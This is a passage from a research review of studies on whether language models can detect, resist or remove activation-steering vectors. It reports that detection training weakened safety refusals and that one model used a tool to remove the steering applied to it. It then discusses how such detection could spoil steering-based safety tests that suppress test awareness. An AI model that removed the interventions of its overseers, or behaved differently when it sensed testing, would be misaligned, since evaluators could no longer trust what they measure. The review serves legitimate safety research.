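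Gemma's detection rate rose steeply with injection strength, from 0% at strength 0.5 to 56% at 1 and 94% at 2, an even steeper rise than the formula allows. A detector that followed the formula and matched the two higher rates would have caught about 29% of injections at strength 0.5 and raised a false alarm in about 10% of clean trials, but Gemma did neither. The formula explains why detection is learnable and why direction matters, but is only a rough model of what the network does.

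### Turning toward a shared direction

Fonseca Rivera and Africa next traced how the injected vectors changed as they passed through the trained Gemma model. At each layer, they subtracted the unsteered residual stream from the steered one. They averaged the last-layer differences over many training concepts and called the result the detection direction.

For 18 new concepts, the cosine similarity between the difference and the detection direction rose gradually from about 0.2 at the injection layer to about 0.75 at the last layer. Vectors for unrelated concepts therefore start out pointing in different directions but largely align by the last layer. For "anger", the final difference strongly favoured the token "Yes" over "No".

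To test whether this final difference causes the report, the researchers predicted it from the original vector and added the predicted difference at the last layer. This gave a detection probability of 0.503, almost the same as the 0.502 from ordinary steering. Adding the original vector at the last layer gave 0.326, slightly below the 0.348 without any injection. The layers in between therefore have to transform the vector before it can produce a report.

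Their formula for predicting the final difference is less impressive than it looks. For new concepts, its predictions had a cosine similarity of 0.85 to the real differences, but guessing the detection direction every time should already give about 0.75. (They report only 0.31 for a constant guess of this kind, which is hard to reconcile with their other figure.)

Removing the five most important attention heads in any layer changed the detection rate by less than 3%, so detection does not depend on a small group of heads. The untrained model already transforms injected vectors in a similar way, but toward a different direction, which does not trigger a report in the trained model. The researchers conclude that training redirected an existing process. Singh and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on such a task may install a mechanism specific to it. The researchers' conclusion is compatible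 with this warning, because the part of the process that leads to a report appeared only with training.

### What the training cost

Detection training badly damaged Gemma's general abilities. The researchers could reduce the damage by weakening the LoRA adapter. The table shows how weakening it affected detection and scores on MMLU, a knowledge test, and GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems.

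| Adapter strength | Detection (%) | MMLU (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 73.9 | 82.8 |
| 0.5 | 43 | 70.9 | 78.1 |
| 0.7 | 77 | 67.0 | 66.5 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 58.0 | 33.2 |
| Full | 95 | 51.1 | 13.0 |

Fonseca Rivera and Africa call a strength of 0.9 a favourable setting, but at that strength the model solved fewer than half as many maths problems as before. The Qwen models' performance declined less.

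Such damage is not inevitable. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* describes training small Llama models to say which of ten sentences contained an injected vector. The researchers varied the injection layer at random during training. The 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 9.6%, about chance, to 60.6% on average, while its MMLU score fell only from 49.1% to 46.7%. The 8-billion-parameter model's MMLU score fell from 69.6% to 67.7%, but its accuracy rose much less, from 16.8% to 28.3%.

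The skill did not clearly carry over to a related task. When the smallest model had to say which of two injections was stronger, its average accuracy rose from 30.2% to at most 52.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy did reach 100% at the best combinations of layer and strength.

### Detection without resistance

Fonseca Rivera and Africa then tested whether models trained to detect steering could resist it. They took 150 factual questions, paired each correct answer with a plausible wrong one, and steered the models toward the wrong answer at six strengths from 4 to 32. The table shows the share of trials in which a model gave that wrong answer.

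| Model | Detection after training (%) | Steered to wrong answer, before training (%) | Steered to wrong answer, after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 90.8 | 14.1 | 39.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 95.5 | 21.2 | 34.8 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 50.0 | 33.0 | 45.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 43.3 | 33.0 | 42.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85.5 | 24.2 | 28.6 |

After detection training, all five models became easier to steer to a wrong answer, by about 4 to 25 percentage points. The researchers suggest that the training may make models more susceptible, because they say the largest rise occurred in the model with the strongest detection. But Qwen 2.5 32B detected more injections than Gemma and had a smaller rise, and Qwen 2.5 7B had the smallest rise despite detecting 85.5% of injections.

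Part of the rise comes from the scoring, which does not count an incoherent answer as the targeted wrong one. Strong steering often made the untrained models incoherent. At strength 32, 55% of the untrained Qwen 32B model's answers were incoherent, while the trained models stayed fluent. Suppose a model gives incoherent answers in 55% of trials and the targeted wrong answer in half of the rest, or 22.5% of all trials. If training only made its answers coherent, and half of them were still the targeted wrong one, the rate would rise to 50% even though the vector influenced coherent answers no more than before.

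Safety behaviour also got worse after detection training. Without steering, Qwen 2.5 32B, the only model in this test, complied with 1% of 100 harmful requests before the training and 23% after it. When the researchers steered both versions toward compliance, the trained one complied 32 to 36 percentage points more often. This gap is larger than the 22 points without steering, so steering also raised compliance more in the trained version.

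Fonseca Rivera and Africa offer two explanations for the lack of resistance. First, the process that produces a report does not feed back into the rest of the computation in a way that cancels the vector's effect. Second, fine-tuning overwrote some of what the models needed to recall facts and refuse harmful requests, even though half of the training data was ordinary instructions.

Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment can't distinguish them because it has no comparison models that were fine-tuned the same amount on something other than detection. The researchers also don't report detection rates for the resistance trials, so it isn't clear how often the models detected the vectors they failed to resist. The results show that training a model to report steering doesn't also make it resist steering. However, the training never rewarded correct answers under steering, and a model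 trained for both might still learn to do both.

### Stopping and starting again

Resistance can also appear without any training for it. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered five models off topic and looked for answers in which the model broke off and started again. They asked everyday questions, such as how to organise a closet, and added a sparse autoencoder feature for an unrelated subject at every token of the answer. They adjusted the steering strength for each feature so that first attempts would average about 30 out of 100.

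In one example, researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probability while steering it toward body positions. The model wrote about standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability. An AI judge scored the first attempt 0 and the second 75. The steering was still active during the second attempt, which contained an out-of-place reference to a law of optics.

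Llama-3.3-70B restarted its answer in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers. The new attempt was better in about half of these cases, or 3.8% of all answers. The four smaller models, from the Llama and Gemma families, stayed below 1%. No model restarted in 7,892 trials without steering. Vectors made from Wikipedia articles gave a similar recovery rate of 3.6% in Llama-3.3-70B, so the effect does not depend on sparse autoencoder features.

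The figures include only explicit restarts, so they leave out any answers that returned to the topic without comment. Steering the large model at layer 33 may have raised its figure. McKenzie and colleagues chose that layer because it produced clearer cases of recovery, although the model's sparse autoencoder came from layer 50.

An instruction to stop and get back on track after going off topic raised the restart rate from 7.4% to 31.7% and the recovery rate from 3.8% to 14.8%. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on invented examples of self-correction was less successful. The model restarted more often, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed the same. As with detection training, the model learned to make the right kind of statement but did not get better at overcoming the vector. However, the training examples involved no steering, so this model had no practice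 in overcoming it either.

### The 26 features

To look for the internal cause, McKenzie and colleagues gave Llama-3.3-70B its own answers paired with either the right or the wrong questions. They found 26 features whose activity differed between the two cases. Setting all 26 to zero during steering reduced the restart rate from 7.4% to 5.5% and the recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8%. Removing random features with similar activity caused no reduction.

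The features therefore contribute to restarts, but three quarters of the restarts happened without them. They also don't clearly detect off-topic text, since about half were no more active on mismatched answers than on matching ones. Their labels include hesitation markers and document formatting.

McKenzie and colleagues repeated the test with 20 new questions and report that removing subsets of the 26 features reduced the recovery rate by 30 to 45%. Removing all 26 reduced it by about a quarter, from 5.0% to 3.8%. With fewer than 240 answers in each condition, that is a difference of about three answers, so the repeat adds little to the main result.

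### Reading the text or resisting the vector

A model that restarts its answer might have detected the steering vector, or it might have read what it wrote and noticed it was off topic. To find out which, McKenzie and colleagues copied the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered, off-topic answers into a fresh conversation and let the model continue without steering.

| Condition | Restarted | Restarts that improved the answer |
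|---|---|---|
| Unsteered, continuing the off-topic text | 7.0–13.5% | About 95% |
| Steered, same questions | 2–3% | About 50% |

The unsteered model had no vector to detect and still restarted, so reading the off-topic text is enough to cause a restart. The difference between 2–3% and 7–13.5% exaggerates the effect of steering on restarts, because the researchers had to choose questions that produced long off-topic answers, which excluded questions where the steered model corrected itself early. But the main conclusion doesn't depend on that difference. These restarts would not count as introspective awareness under Lindsey's criteria, because the model can get the information from text it has already written.

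The other question is how the model stays on topic afterwards, while the vector is still pushing it away. Perhaps the new on-topic text is enough to keep it there. McKenzie and colleagues tested this with 447 successful recoveries, scoring how relevant the steered text was in three conditions:

| Text before the scored part | Average relevance score |
|---|---|
| None | 8.7 |
| On-topic text of matching length, written without steering | 30.4 |
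| The model's own correction | 54.5 |

On-topic text helped, but the model did much better after its own correction. The researchers conclude that recent text explains about half of the improvement and that the rest may come from the wording of the correction or from internal mechanisms that resist the vector.

A simpler explanation, which they don't discuss, is selection. They chose these episodes because the model had recovered, so the text after the correction was already selected for being good. The continuations of the matching text were not selected this way. Suppose that steered continuations of on-topic text score 60 half of the time and 0 otherwise. An unselected set would average 30, while a set chosen for its success would average 60. This difference is close to the gap they found, and only about half of the model's restarts under steering succeed. A fairer test would generate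 new continuations from the point just after each correction, including the corrections that failed. Until someone runs it, the evidence for sustained resistance is weak.

### Letting a model switch the steering off

A model that can't overcome a vector might still remove it if it had the means. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) gave OLMo-2-32B a tool that cleared an unexplained "adjustment" to its internals. The model had no training in detecting steering. The adjustment was a vector running from negative feelings, such as dread, to positive ones, such as contentment.

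The model used the tool on about 35% of turns when steered toward negative feelings at full strength and on about 21% at half strength. The rate was 4 to 5% for positive steering and about 7% for random vectors. In one conversation, the model wrote that it had no personal experiences and removed the steering in the same turn.

This is the clearest case of a model acting against steering, but it doesn't show that the model detected the vector unaided. Berg and Kaiser told the model that there was an adjustment and let it see the text it wrote while steered. The vector was also active while the model decided whether to use the tool, and steering toward distress or frustration may make a model more likely to reset things whether or not it notices the vector.

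### What this means for safety tests

Steering-based safety tests depend on the model not noticing the steering. Fonseca Rivera and Africa show that this condition can fail after about four hours of training on a single graphics processor. A developer who trained a model to report steering, perhaps to make it more transparent, could no longer assume in later tests that the steering would go unnoticed.

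Their results are much less informative about models without such training. Before training, the same seven models detected at most 8.1% of injections. Such low rates don't prove that a model has registered nothing, since detection was much higher with the explanatory document used by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues and with the bias vector in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. But in both cases the researchers asked the model about injections, which safety testers don't do. Nobody has shown that a model without this training notices the steering in a safety test and behaves better because of it.

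Anthropic's testers subtracted vectors for test awareness at every token position, while Fonseca Rivera and Africa added concept vectors at a single position. Their detector responds only to directions close to those it was trained on, so it may not respond to a test-awareness vector.

The restarts in Llama-3.3-70B are a smaller problem for testers because they are rare and visible in the text, so a tester can find and exclude the affected answers. They may also be rarer in safety tests. McKenzie and colleagues left out abstract features because models have trouble recognising abstract steering as abnormal, and being in a test is a fairly abstract idea.

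A model that concluded from the steering that it was being tested could spoil the test without resisting the vector in general. But the vector in such a test suppresses the idea of being tested, so a model that detects steering but can't resist it might not draw that conclusion. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* gives some evidence that the suppression works. It reports that steering made a model trained to behave differently in tests act as it would in real use, though that model had no training in detecting steering. A direct experiment would apply the same steering to two copies of the model, one trained to detect injections and the other trained equally hard on something else, and compare how often each still behaves as if it were in a test.
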